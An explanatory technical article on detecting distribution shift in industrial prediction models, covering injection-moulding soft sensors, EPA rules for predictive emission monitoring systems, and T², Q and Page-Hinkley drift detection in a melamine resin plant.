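# Detecting shifted sensor data to decide when industrial models need retraining

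## Why industrial models go out of date and what a shift detector can see

Factories measure some quantities cheaply and continuously, such as temperature, pressure and motor speed. Measuring others requires a laboratory, a long wait or destroying the product. Many plants therefore use a statistical model, called a soft sensor or inferential sensor, to estimate the quantities that are hard to measure from those that are easy. Such a model works while production resembles the period its training data came from, which rarely lasts long. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), a paper on process analytics, cites a survey that found maintenance, rather than accuracy, to be the most pressing problem with industrial inferential sensors. A shift detector is a program that compares incoming readings with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ. Plant staff then have to determine whether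 the model is wrong and whether to retrain it.

In injection moulding, a turning screw melts plastic granules and pushes the melt into a mould, and the part drops out after cooling. *Quality Prediction in Injection Molding* (2018) reports that a cycle takes about thirty seconds and that factories often cannot measure the part directly. In *Dynamic Monitoring Method of Polymer Injection Molding Product Quality*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to predict each part's weight from process readings such as the melting time and the temperature of the returning cooling water. They fitted it to 100 consecutive parts without updating it afterwards. Its root-mean-square error rose from about 0.036 over the next 136 parts to 0.065 over the following 128 and 0.077 over the last 36.

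Readings can shift when settings, materials, sensors or machine parts change. A changed setting is the most obvious cause. When an operator doubles the screw speed from 100 to 200 revolutions per minute, friction heats the melt and makes it less dense, so the same stroke delivers a lighter part. Changes in material are harder to spot. Shen and colleagues measured an average viscosity difference of 6.8% between batches of the same grade of plastic, and a thicker melt takes more pressure to push. Sensors also age or get dirty. *Learning Actionable World Models for Industrial Process Control* (2025) describes pressure sensors inside the mould that need cleaning, and dirt can change the pressure curve in the same way as a different injection speed or holding pressure. The check ring, a valve that stops melt from flowing backwards, wears until it leaks and the pressure becomes unsteady. Replacing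 the ring stops the leak, but the readings then differ from those the model learnt from while the old ring was in place.

### Covariate shift and concept drift

Here x is the set of readings for one part and y is its weight. P(x) describes how often each combination of readings occurs, and P(y|x) describes the weights of parts with the same readings. *Covariate shift* is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. *Concept drift* is a change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) also changes. Some authors call the first virtual drift and the second real drift.

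The shift caused by a faulty sensor is easy to misclassify. Suppose a pressure sensor starts to read 5 bar too high. P(x) changes, and so does P(y|x), because a reading of 105 bar now comes from a part that would previously have produced a reading of 100. For the model this is concept drift, even though the parts themselves have not changed.

Without labels, which here are the true part weights, a detector can miss a shift that makes every prediction wrong. In an invented plant with a single sensor, peak pressure averages 100 bar with a standard deviation of 2 bar, and the model has correctly learnt that a part weighs 12.60 g plus 0.01 g for every bar above 100. Then a batch of slightly less dense resin arrives. The pressure keeps its old average and spread, but parts now weigh 0.05 g less at any given pressure. Every prediction is 0.05 g too high, which is two and a half times the usual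 variation from part to part. A detector that monitors only pressure cannot find this shift, because the pressure data have not changed. Adding the model's predictions or confidence does not help, since the model computes both from pressure. A better statistic would not help either, because none of these data contain information about the change in weight.

Suppose the resin stays the same but the operator raises the average pressure to 106 bar. A detector with its upper limit at 106 bar, three standard deviations above the old mean, then flags half of all parts. The predictions are still as accurate as before if the straight line holds at these higher pressures.

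The light resin example is plausible. *Quality Classification of Injection-Molded Components* notes that machine process data cannot capture changes in the raw material's properties, which can affect part quality. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested the same situation on 1.37 million loans, where the true outcome also arrives late. When he altered the outcomes but not the applicants' data, the readings of all four label-free monitors stayed exactly the same in every time window. This result was guaranteed because none of the monitors takes outcomes as input, so the experiment is mainly a check on the software.

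People who rely on label-free detectors assume that P(x) and P(y|x) tend to change together, an assumption that *Time to Retrain?* (2024) states explicitly. It is often reasonable. In the moulding data, the distributions of melting time and return-water temperature both differed significantly between the training parts and the later ones. The correlation between melting time and weight also fell from 0.65 to 0.32 within 15 parts, which Shen and colleagues interpret as a change in P(y|x). This is plausible but not conclusive, since the correlation can also fall when melting time varies over a narrower range.

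Where this assumption fails, only labels help, and a plant can usually get few of them, so it matters which parts it measures. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) addresses drift that affects only one region of the inputs, such as one product variant among many. A few randomly chosen labels would mostly fall outside that region.

Harmless shifts are also common. In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) monitored three sales-forecasting models at IBM with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Every test was highly significant, but forecast accuracy did not change. Sample size explains much of this, because with 332,000 records in each sample, a gap of 0.0033 is significant at the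 5% level. Each observation period lasted a few weeks at most, so the study cannot show that such drift stays harmless.

A larger comparison, in *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It tested 15 existing detectors on fourteen shifts, seven of which lowered the prediction model's accuracy by less than about 4.8 percentage points or raised it. On one of those seven, the Adult Income records, accuracy rose by 9.4 points, yet detectors based on Mahalanobis distance, on nearest neighbours and on a two-sample test raised the alarm every time. On six of the seven, the nearest-neighbour detector raised the alarm in more than three quarters of trials. The paper's own method, CALD, tries to detect harm to the model's accuracy instead of unfamiliar data. It briefly retrains the model's output layers to contradict the model's original predictions on the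 new batch while still predicting a small labelled set correctly, which is easier when the batch is unfamiliar. CALD did better overall but still raised the alarm almost every time on two harmless shifts, in bank-marketing and diabetes data. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method of this kind, with guarantees against both false alarms and missed failures, but only under assumptions about the kind of shift.

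Whether a covariate shift is harmless also depends on the model. Shen and colleagues treat the shift as a matter of rescaling the inputs, which seems too simple. A network fitted to 100 parts may behave unpredictably outside the range of those parts, so in the invented plant the straight line at 106 bar is an untested assumption until someone weighs a few parts.

### From score to deployment

The industrial cases use different sensors and algorithms but follow the same sequence: scoring each input, setting a threshold for flagging, combining the flags over time, finding the cause, obtaining reference measurements, retraining, validating, and deploying. Some plants skip a step, and identifying which one is usually worthwhile.

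For the *score*, Shen and colleagues used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into a few numbers and then rebuilds the readings from them. It rebuilds unfamiliar readings less accurately, so its error can serve as an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, a number that rises as an input becomes less like the training data. They set the *threshold* at the mean error on the training parts plus six standard deviations. (For models that predict emissions, the law partly determines the permitted input range.) To *combine flags*, they declared drift when more than 60% of the parts in a sliding window of 100 exceeded the threshold.

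In a replay of recorded production, the first alarm came at part 216. Operators then weighed the next 20 parts, the *reference measurements*, and the system retrained the model on the original 100 parts plus these 20. The old model kept predicting until the new one took over at part 237. Over the following 128 parts, the new model's error was 0.0375, compared with 0.0650 if the old model had stayed in use. A second alarm at part 344 started the process again. The replay assumed that retraining would finish within one moulding cycle.

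The refreshed autoencoder still flagged an average of 41% of the parts in that stretch, even though the refreshed weight model predicted about as accurately as the original had at the start. The same data that provide the successful example therefore also show that a high flag rate can occur while a model is still accurate.

Two links are missing from this version of the chain. An alarm leads straight to weighing whether to retrain, with no search for the cause. If the cause were a dirty pressure sensor, retraining would be a mistake, because the model would learn the distorted readings and go wrong again once the sensor was cleaned. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that a real change in the population and a fault in the data pipeline can produce the same shift in the inputs. They reproduce both kinds of change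 on older data with known labels to estimate how well the model is doing now and how much a repair would improve it.

Much of the evidence about causes is in maintenance records and shift reports. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge from such records whether an error looks like a fixed sensor offset, a scaling error, a change in load, a change in how fast the process responds or a change in the relation to the output. The method then adds a bounded correction on top of the original model, which stays unchanged. On a mineral thickening process and a simulated penicillin fermentation, this cut the mean absolute error by over 20% in the major shift settings.

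The other missing step is validation. Shen and colleagues swap in the new model as soon as training ends. Twenty fresh parts are not many, and a plant would normally hold back some labelled samples to check that the new model beats the old one. Zong and colleagues add that in many plants the model has been formally approved, and changing its parameters invalidates that approval.

Weighing 20 mouldings to get reference measurements is quick, but in the process industries sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining can take hours or days, according to Zong and colleagues. *Data Quality Over Quantity* warns that laboratory instruments drift too, and that a model's apparent error can drop sharply after someone recalibrates them. The survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) reports that full retraining is less popular for soft sensors than a bias update, which shifts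 the model's output towards recent laboratory values. For the light resin, subtracting 0.05 g from the output would fully correct the error.

### Flagging a sample and detecting drift

A detector flags individual inputs, but drift is a change across a sequence of them. Shen and colleagues report that after a five-minute stop, the first two parts came out markedly heavier, and the weight then settled back. It would be right to flag those two parts, but not to retrain the model because of them. A process can also change without any single part looking odd. If the average of a reading moves by one standard deviation, nearly every value still lies within the old three-sigma limits, but the mean of 100 independent readings sits ten standard errors from its old value.

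Researchers use two numbers to measure how well a detector flags single inputs. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen known one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. *FPR95* is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the known ones, so lower is better. The "false positive" in the name is a novel input accepted as known. Some papers instead report the share of novel inputs caught when 5% of known inputs are falsely flagged, which is one minus FPR95 on the same inputs. Nguyen and colleagues report the equivalent figure for whole batches.

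Neither number directly shows how well a detector would work in a factory. A threshold that accepts 95% of known parts flags 50 good ones out of every thousand, and AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no plant would use. An accurate model is also not necessarily a good detector. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, compared more than 500 models and found that accuracy and OOD detection were largely independent of each other.

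The relevant measures for drift detection involve time. The *false alarm rate* is how often alarms occur while nothing relevant to the model has changed, for example per month. The *detection delay* is the time, or the number of samples, between a change and the alarm. Reducing one tends to increase the other. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) takes the usual approach of first guaranteeing a limit on false alarms and then trying to shorten the average detection delay. The delay depends largely on the window. If the moulding alarm uses a window of 100 parts and triggers when more than 60% are flagged, a sudden change that makes every part unfamiliar takes 61 parts to trigger it, starting from a window with no flags. At thirty seconds a cycle, that is about half an hour. A shorter window reacts faster but is noisier, and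 *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) treats this trade-off as inherent. It adds that, outside synthetic data, the times of real changes are usually unknown, so even a correct alarm is hard to confirm.

If a plant makes 1,000 parts a day and its detector wrongly flags 1% of normal parts, the detector will raise about 10 flags on a day with nothing wrong. If the parts are independent, the daily count follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.15. If the plant sets its alarm at 25 flags, nearly five standard deviations above the mean, the exact binomial probability of a false alarm on a normal day is about 4 in 100,000, which works out to roughly one false alarm every 65 years.

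But consecutive parts are not independent, because they share the same melt, mould temperature and sensor condition. In one run that Shen and colleagues describe, a water leak disturbed the mould temperature, and part weight took about ten cycles to settle after the repair. Suppose all the false flags come from brief disturbances like this, which occur once a day on average and each cause ten parts in a row to be flagged. The detector still flags 1% of parts, or 10 a day on average, but three disturbances in a day are now enough for an alarm. If disturbances occur at random, that happens on 8% of days, so a false alarm comes about every twelve days instead of every 65 years.

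Correlation between flags multiplies the variance of the count by roughly 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …), where ρₖ is the correlation between flags k parts apart. In the example, this factor is about ten, so the standard deviation is 10 instead of 3.15, and the alarm level is only one and a half standard deviations above the mean.

The same problem affects rules that look more cautious. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026), a paper on soft sensors, suggests as a rule of thumb that retraining may start once a monitoring metric has exceeded its threshold for K consecutive windows. If the windows slide forward one part at a time, as in the moulding study, consecutive windows share 99 of their 100 parts, so five exceedances in a row are hardly more evidence than one. Formal guarantees have the same weakness. Nguyen and colleagues prove that CALD's chance of a false alarm on a batch is at most α + 1/(K+1),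 where α is the chosen level and K here is the number of calibration batches, but the proof requires the batches to be independent draws. Even when the guarantee applies, a plant that tests its thousand daily parts in batches of 128 would get a false alarm every two or three days at a 5% level.

A safer way to set the alarm than using the formula is to run the detector over a long period of production that engineers accept as normal, including restarts and small leaks, and count how often the daily total reaches 25. A plant that wants no more than one false alarm a year needs several years of normal production to verify that rate, and few processes stay the same for that long.

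## A legal input range for models that predict emissions

Plants that burn fuel often have to show that the nitrogen oxides (NOx) or other pollutants in their exhaust stay below a legal limit. They usually measure these pollutants with a gas analyser on the stack. A predictive emission monitoring system (PEMS) replaces the analyser with a model that estimates emissions from process readings such as engine speed, fuel flow and air temperature. Southern Research Institute's *Greenhouse Gas Verification Guideline Series Parametric Emissions Monitoring System (PEMS)* (2001) explains that a plant saves the cost of the analyser, its sampling equipment and its calibration gases, and that many engines already have the sensors the model needs. However, the initial mapping, in which a test crew measures the exhaust while engineers run the engine through a wide range of conditions, can be expensive.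 These measurements become the model's training labels.

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides when such a model is good enough. *Performance Specification 16* (2023) covers predictive emissions monitoring systems (PEMS) installed after 24 April 2009 that plants use to show compliance with several sets of federal air standards. The notice that introduced the rule, *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009), says that no federal regulation required a PEMS at the time, but some plants had permission to use one instead of an analyser.

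### The operating envelope

Before certification, the operator lists the model's inputs, normally at least three, and gives each a minimum and a maximum. EPA calls these ranges the *operating envelope*. For example, a gas turbine's envelope might be 80–100% for load and 5–35 °C for the incoming air. At 75% load the model would still produce a number, but the plant could not use it to show compliance, even if it were accurate. The PEMS must also include a plan for detecting when an input is outside the envelope and notifying the operator.

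This is a very simple shift detector, in which the score is whether any input lies outside its range. It doesn't need to combine flags over time, because each flag invalidates only the data from that moment, and no set number of exceedances triggers a new test or retraining.

The operator has to justify the envelope with development data, information from the vendor or engineering calculations. If the ranges are unclear or lack supporting data, the PEMS may run only within the range of inputs that occurred during the certification test. A well-documented envelope can therefore extend beyond the tested range. Plants have a reason to want a wide envelope, since they lose usable data with every exceedance. A calculation is weaker evidence than a measurement, so inspectors have reason to ask which edges of the envelope rest on calculation alone. For regression models, the operator must make the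 training data available, which helps answer that question.

Some conditions, such as fuel type, do not fit into a range, so the operator has to list them separately. The operator may use the PEMS only with fuels that the certification test or the model's training covered. The operator also has to evaluate seasonal effects unless it can show that they are negligible. It cannot set outdoor humidity for a test, so it measures the effect of humidity and extrapolates to the conditions expected later.

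An input can also be wrong while staying inside its range, so the operator must check every sensor at least once a day. The operator can compare duplicate sensors, check a reading against a known value, or use a sub-model that cross-checks the sensors against one another. If the system replaces a failed sensor's reading with an estimate, the plant needs EPA's approval before using the result. The rule also defines a working sensor as defective if it reads outside the envelope. That makes sense legally because the emission figure is invalid either way, but a maintenance team still has to find out whether the sensor has failed.

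### Accuracy tests

The envelope and the daily check look only at inputs. If a turbine ages and emits more NOx at the same settings, every reading may stay in range while the model goes wrong. To find such concept drift, the operator has to compare the predictions with direct measurements of the exhaust. EPA requires the following checks of a PEMS that a plant uses to show continual compliance:

| Check | When | Exhaust measurements | Limit above 100 ppm |
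|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor check | Daily | None | None |
| Relative accuracy audit | Each quarter without a yearly test | At least 3 of 30 minutes | 10% |
| Relative accuracy test audit | Yearly | At least 9 of 21 minutes, at normal load | 10%, with a margin for uncertainty |
| Certification | At the start, and again after certain changes | At least 27 of 21 minutes, 9 at each of three loads | 10% at each load, with the same margin, plus three statistical tests |

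A PEMS that only reports excess emissions needs 9 certification runs instead of 27 and skips the statistical tests.

The yearly test and the certification use a measure called relative accuracy:

RA = (|d̄| + cc) / R̄, with cc = t × S / √n

Here d̄ is the mean difference between measured and predicted emissions, R̄ is the mean measured value, S is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of runs. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and is 2.306 for nine runs. The term cc makes the test harder to pass when the predictions are erratic or the runs are few. The quarterly audit leaves out cc and compares two averages.

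The limits loosen at lower concentrations, to 20% between 10 and 100 ppm and to an absolute difference of 2 ppm below 10 ppm. In the quarterly audit, however, the two limits overlap. EPA said in *Testing Provisions for Air Emission Sources* (2023) that it had lowered the threshold for the 2 ppm limit from 20 ppm to 10 ppm, but eCFR's *Appendix B to Part 60*, the government's continuously updated online edition of the rule, still had 20 ppm in August 2026. A plant at 15 ppm therefore faces both a 20% limit (3 ppm) and a 2 ppm limit.

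Before the rule took effect, several companies objected that gas analysers only had to meet a 20% limit. EPA replied that the 20% limit reflected the analysers of the 1970s, and that the great majority of the PEMS it had data on could repeatedly meet 10%. One commenter saw no value in quarterly audits, arguing that PEMS were inherently reliable. EPA answered that it knew of no data showing that a PEMS stays accurate over long periods. It also noted that most PEMS are not suited to the daily calibration checks that analysers undergo, in which a technician feeds the analyser a gas of known concentration.

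Three half-hour measurements a quarter are still very few labels. A model that goes wrong the day after an audit can produce bad figures for about three months before the next one. After a model passes a year of audits and the yearly test, the operator may switch to a single audit midway between yearly tests, which extends the possible delay to about six months. All runs of the yearly test can take place at normal load, so a model that has drifted only at low load could pass every year. EPA proposed to extend the yearly test to three loads and to add the statistical tests, but after public comments it left that part of the rule unchanged.

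In 2018 the standards body CEN published a European counterpart, CEN/TS 17198, as a technical specification, which ranks below a full European standard. It adapts the European quality-assurance scheme for gas analysers to PEMS. It too relies on calibration against reference measurements, checks during operation and a yearly comparison.

### Retraining and recertification

The operator must certify the PEMS again after a failed quarterly or yearly audit, or after a change that could significantly alter the emission rate. EPA's examples of such changes are turbine ageing, process modifications, new operating modes and changes to emission controls. The operator then has 60 operating days or 180 calendar days to recertify, whichever ends first. A unit that runs every day has two months, but a reserve unit that runs one day in five has the full 180 days, because it would take 300 days to accumulate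 60 operating days.

The rule's example is a plant that certified its PEMS at 80–100% of capacity and later wants to run at 50–100%. The plant must repeat the accuracy test, and the statistical tests where they apply, to show that the model works over the wider range. The operator knows the date of that change, but has to judge when turbine ageing has become significant, and in practice the first firm evidence of it may well be a failed audit.

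Replacing a sensor has lighter consequences. The operator must run a new relative accuracy test if the sensor supplies a critical input and the replacement has a different output or scaling, or changes the model's historical training data. No test is needed if the replacement behaves identically, or if the input is minor and the accuracy of the PEMS is unaffected. The distinction is sensible because a new scaling is concept drift for the model, like the 5 bar error in the pressure sensor from the previous section.

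None of these events requires retraining, because recertification tests only whether the model agrees with measurements. In the load example, a model whose training data already included 50% load may pass unchanged. If it fails, the plant will probably have to retrain it and test again. The operator must complete all training before certification begins, so it cannot refit the model to the test results. This requirement also provides the validation step that the injection-moulding system lacked.

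Section 9 of the specification, on quality control, covers training only briefly. Its table of ongoing tests lists PEMS training as optional after the initial accuracy test and after later yearly ones. The results are acceptable if they pass an F-test, which checks whether predictions and measurements differ too much in their variance, and the correlation between the two is at least 0.8. A test of the sensor alerts is optional after each training. The section does not specify how old the training data may be or how many alarms should lead to retraining.

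The effect of retraining on the audit schedule is also somewhat unclear. In its 2009 notice, EPA wrote that an operator could switch to fewer audits only after passing the earlier ones "without PEMS training or tuning". The section of the rule that allows fewer audits does not contain that condition. An operator who follows the notice has a reason not to retrain a mediocre model as long as it keeps passing.

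A steady error has a simpler repair. If the mean difference d̄ exceeds cc, the operator must multiply later predictions by a correction factor. This resembles the bias update common in other soft sensors and leaves the model unchanged. Plants in emissions trading programmes come under a separate, stricter rule and may have to go back to the regulator to change a PEMS. EPA's list of petition responses under that rule includes one from May 2025 on changes to the PEMS approval for eight units at the T H Wharton plant.

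### A test on a pipeline engine

Southern Research Institute's *ANR Pipeline Company Parametric Emissions Monitoring System (PEMS) Technology Verification Report* (2000) describes an August 1999 test of ANR's model on a 6,000-horsepower gas engine that drives pipeline compressors. The test was part of an EPA programme and took place a decade before the specification took effect. The model first estimates emissions from speed and torque, then adjusts the estimate for ignition timing, engine efficiency, and the temperature and pressure of the intake air.

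Under normal operation, the mean difference for NOx was 71.4 ppm over 11 valid runs, with a standard deviation of 26.9 ppm. With t at 2.228, cc is 18.1 ppm. The institute reported a relative accuracy of 11.2%, which implies a mean measured value of about 800 ppm. The relative accuracy was well within the 20% limit the institute applied, but it would narrowly fail today's 10% limit. The same model would probably have passed today's quarterly audit. The mean difference alone was about 9% of the mean measured value, and if three independent runs varied as much as those in the test, their average would stay within 10% about 70% of the time.

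Much of this error may have come from the labels. Before the test, two crews measured the same exhaust side by side. The first crew, whose data ANR had used to build the model, measured about 11% less NOx than the second crew, which later tested the model. The model's predictions were too low by a similar amount. For hydrocarbons the two crews differed by 79%, and the institute found that the first crew had departed from the official method in several ways. A plant in this position could retrain its model on new measurements that also contain errors.

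The testers then disturbed the engine in 24 runs, at three combinations of speed and torque. ANR's staff changed the temperature setting for the intake air, raised or lowered the airflow, and moved the ignition timing by hand. To disturb the efficiency value, they held the computer's horsepower figure constant while they changed the engine's actual load. Each disturbance was large enough to set off an alert or an alarm.

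At low intake pressure, the engine emitted about 40% more NOx than at high pressure. The predictions also rose, but their average error was 19%, compared with 5% at high pressure. (One sentence of the report reverses these two error figures, but its summary gives 19% for low pressure.) Cooler intake air raised NOx by about 10%, but the predictions did not change. At low efficiency the model predicted 8–23% too little NOx, and at high efficiency 3–30% too much. The higher ignition settings added about 1 gram of NOx per horsepower-hour, but the predictions rose by at most 0.14 grams and were 14–24% too low.

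The model under-reported NOx in all six runs for low efficiency and high ignition settings. This contradicts ANR's claim that the model over-reports emissions when it is wrong, although Southern Research Institute concluded that the data supported the claim. Unfamiliar inputs are not an obvious explanation for these errors. ANR had deliberately varied the same four quantities when it mapped the engine in July, so ranges based on the mapping data might well have included most of the test values.

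To imitate sensor failures, the testers kept the engine at a steady speed and load and altered the sensor signals in its control software, first one at a time and then in pairs. With false ignition or fuel-flow signals, the NOx predictions stayed within 25% of the measured values. The intake-air sensors had backups, and ANR had designed the PEMS to use whichever reading gave the higher NOx estimate. But the engine's controller also received the false signals. When a temperature sensor read too high, the controller increased the cooling, so the real temperature and NOx emissions fell while the prediction stayed high. When a pressure sensor read too low, the controller raised the pressure until the engine nearly shut down. With both signals set too low, the model predicted 234% more NOx than was measured, but the testers had to abort that run, and the institute says the figure may be unreliable.

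The alarms worked as intended. This was close to guaranteed, because the testers pushed each signal past a preset level and the system reported any signal that stayed past it for 15 seconds. The duplicate sensors were more informative because they helped identify the cause. An alert from one sensor of a pair pointed to a sensor fault, and alerts from both pointed to the engine. Where there was only one sensor, the system could not distinguish between these causes. The tests took place within weeks of the mapping, so they cannot show how the model would have performed later.

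### Unusual combinations of ordinary values

The main advantage of an operating envelope is that anyone can check it. An inspector needs only the list of ranges and the log of readings, which leave little room to dispute whether a reading fell outside its range. A threshold on a neural network's reconstruction error would be much harder to defend in an enforcement case.

The drawback is that each range ignores the other inputs. In the engine test, at 94% torque, the intake pressure varied between 18.4 and 19.8 psi at 350 rpm, and between 12.9 and 14.5 psi at 280 rpm. An envelope drawn around these runs would allow any speed from 280 to 350 rpm and any pressure from 12.9 to 19.8 psi. A reading of 13 psi at 350 rpm would pass both checks, although it is 5.4 psi below the lowest pressure in the test at that speed and torque. This gap matters because low pressure was one of the conditions in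 which NOx rose sharply and the predictions got worse. Narrowing the pressure range to exclude 13 psi would also reject normal readings at 280 rpm.

The daily sensor check may partly solve this problem. A sub-model that estimates each reading from the others would flag 13 psi as implausible at 350 revolutions. But the operator can choose a spot check instead, which would not flag a sensor that correctly measures an unusual pressure. A plant could also define separate ranges for each speed and load, but the number of ranges grows quickly with each added input. A more general solution is to measure how far the readings, taken together, are from the training data, as the drift detection at a melamine resin plant does.

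## Detecting drift in infrared spectra at a melamine resin plant

Melamine formaldehyde resin is a plastic used in coatings and adhesives that hardens permanently when heated. It forms in a heated reactor, where small molecules link into ever larger ones, and the plant has to stop the reaction at the right moment. *Calibration Model Maintenance in Melamine Resin Production* (Nikzad-Langerodi, Lughofer and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that helps Metadynea, an Austrian producer, find that moment. The model predicts the resin's *turbidity point* (or cloud point), the temperature at which a sample starts to turn cloudy, which shows how far the reaction has gone. The study is an early example of a nearly complete process, from drift alarm to updated model.

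To measure the turbidity point directly, an operator has to walk to the reactor, draw a sample and test it. This takes one to two minutes per sample, according to *Ensembled Self-Adaptive Fuzzy Calibration Models for On-line Cloud Point Prediction*, a 2013 paper by Cernuda, Lughofer and colleagues on the same plant. The operator has to repeat the test during a batch, and the resin keeps reacting in the meantime. Nikzad-Langerodi and colleagues say that plants often run the reaction more slowly than they could to avoid missing the end point.

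A near-infrared spectrometer can do this job continuously. At Metadynea, optical fibres connect one spectrometer to three probes, each in a different reactor. Light from a halogen lamp passes through one millimetre of resin at the probe, and the instrument records how much the resin absorbs at each of 2,753 wavelengths. The model uses 346 of them, which company experts and their research partners chose because absorption at those wavelengths changes as the resin forms. The control system uses the model's prediction to end the batch without human intervention, so a wrong prediction can spoil the product.

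The spectra change for reasons unrelated to the resin. *Dynamically Slided Chemometric Models for Robust On-line Prediction of Cloud Point* (2015) reports that fixed models did poorly over about six months, especially when the lamp dimmed or staff replaced it, and lists changes in the raw materials as another suspected cause. Cernuda and colleagues saw errors start to grow after about two weeks. On one of four resin recipes, a fixed model trained on the first third of the data had an error of 13.6% of the turbidity point's range, compared with 4.7% for the same type of model updated after every sample. But updating this often requires a reference measurement for every sample, which the spectrometer is meant to make unnecessary. Nikzad-Langerodi and colleagues therefore wanted a system that needs measurements only after a drift, and then only for a few samples.

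### Partial least squares, T² and Q

Neighbouring wavelengths in a spectrum carry almost the same information, so ordinary regression can give two neighbours huge weights of opposite sign that cancel out in the training data but not in new data. *Partial least squares* (PLS) avoids this by first combining the wavelengths into a few new variables, called latent variables. The first is the weighted sum of wavelengths that has the highest covariance with the turbidity point, among all sums whose squared weights add up to one. Each later one follows the same rule but must be uncorrelated with those before it. An ordinary linear regression then predicts the turbidity point from the latent variables. The melamine models had eight or nine latent variables. A sample's value on a latent variable is its *score*.

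A PLS model thus uses only a few directions in the 346-dimensional space of spectra and ignores the rest. These few directions form the model's subspace. *Hotelling's T²* measures how far a new spectrum is from the centre of the training data within that subspace:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + t_A²/λ_A

Here A is the number of latent variables, t_j is the score on latent variable j relative to its training mean, and λ_j is the variance of that score in the training data. Each term is the squared distance of a score from its training mean, measured in standard deviations.

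The 2018 paper prints the formula differently, as the sum of (t_j/λ_j)², and calls λ_j an eigenvalue, which here is a variance. This cannot be right, because a score two standard deviations from the mean should add 4 to T², but the printed formula adds 1 if the variance is 4 and 16 if the variance is 0.25. The formula would be correct if λ_j were the standard deviation, so this is probably a slip in notation. The paper's formula for the upper limit of T² also uses the number of wavelengths where the standard version uses the number of training samples. With nine latent variables and the 7,521 training samples of the largest data set, this substitution raises the 95% limit only slightly, from about 17.0 to 17.6.

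T² can flag an unusual combination of readings even when each reading passes a range check. Suppose two standardised readings, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, have a correlation of 0.95. They usually rise and fall together, so the variance is 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 along the diagonal where they are equal, but only 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 across it. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both pass a range check of ±3, and both have a squared distance of 8 from the centre. Because (2, 2) lies along the diagonal, its T² is 8/1.95, or about 4, which is below the 95% limit of about 6. The point (2, −2) lies across the diagonal, so its T² is 8/0.05 = 160. The range check misses this unusual combination, and the emission model's operating envelope had the same problem with an intake pressure of 13 psi at 350 rpm.

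T² has a gap of its own. If the model in this example kept only the diagonal as its single latent variable, the T² of (2, −2) would be zero, because the point has no component in that direction. The *Q residual* covers this case. It is the squared distance between a spectrum x and the closest point in the model's subspace:

Q = ‖x − xPPᵀ‖²

The columns of P span the subspace. In the example, Q is 0 for (2, 2) and 8 for (2, −2), compared with an average of 0.05 in the training data.

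In spectroscopy, a high T² usually means familiar ingredients in unusual amounts, and a high Q means something new, such as an unknown substance or a change in the instrument. Wise and Roginski, in *A Calibration Model Maintenance Roadmap*, illustrated the difference with simulated hydrocarbon mixtures. Their PLS model for iso-octane had an error of 0.22 on normal samples and only 0.33 on samples with very high T², some more than four times the 95% limit. When they added small amounts of xylene, which the training samples had not contained, Q rose to 10–20 times its limit and the error rose to 2.66. Their simulated system was linear, which makes extrapolation easy, so a high T² may lead to larger errors in a real process.

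A high T² or Q does not mean that a prediction is wrong. A new substance can raise Q without affecting the part of the spectrum that matters for the prediction. At the melamine plant, T² was above its 95% limit most of the time while the predictions were mostly fine, so a fixed limit on T² would have been useless as a retraining trigger there. Drug manufacturers still use fixed limits on T² and Q to decide whether to trust a prediction.

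### Committee disagreement and the Page-Hinkley test

Nikzad-Langerodi and colleagues looked for a score that depends on the predictions as well as the spectra. They trained 20 PLS models, each on a random sample of the training data drawn with replacement. They used the average of the 20 predictions as the final prediction and the variance, called the *committee disagreement*, as the score. The predictions tend to vary more where the models have to extrapolate than where the training data determine the answer well. If a new substance has no effect on the predictions, the disagreement stays the same even though Q rises.

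A simple identity connects disagreement to error. For any sample,

average squared error of the 20 models = squared error of their mean + disagreement

Disagreement is therefore a lower bound on the average squared error of the individual models. The paper incorrectly describes it as a lower bound on the committee's error. If two models predict 29 °C and 31 °C and the true value is 30 °C, the models disagree, but their mean, which is the committee's prediction, has no error.

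The opposite case, where the models agree but are wrong, is more dangerous. If a dimming lamp distorts the spectra so that all 20 models predict values 3 °C too high, disagreement stays low. The models can easily make the same error because they were trained on the same data.

The raw disagreement varies a lot from sample to sample. To find lasting changes in it, the researchers used the *Page-Hinkley test*, which adds up how far each new value lies above the average so far:

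S_T = αS_{T−1} + (θ_T − θ̄_{T−1} − δ)

PH_T = S_T − (lowest value of S so far)

Here θ_T is the latest disagreement, θ̄_{T−1} is the average of all earlier values, and δ is a small increase that the plant will tolerate. The original test sets α to 1 and raises an alarm when PH exceeds a fixed level. Suppose disagreement has long averaged 1, δ is 0.1 and the alarm level is 5. A single outlier of 5 adds only 3.9, so there is no alarm. If disagreement rises to 2 and stays there, every sample adds 0.9 and the sixth raises the alarm.

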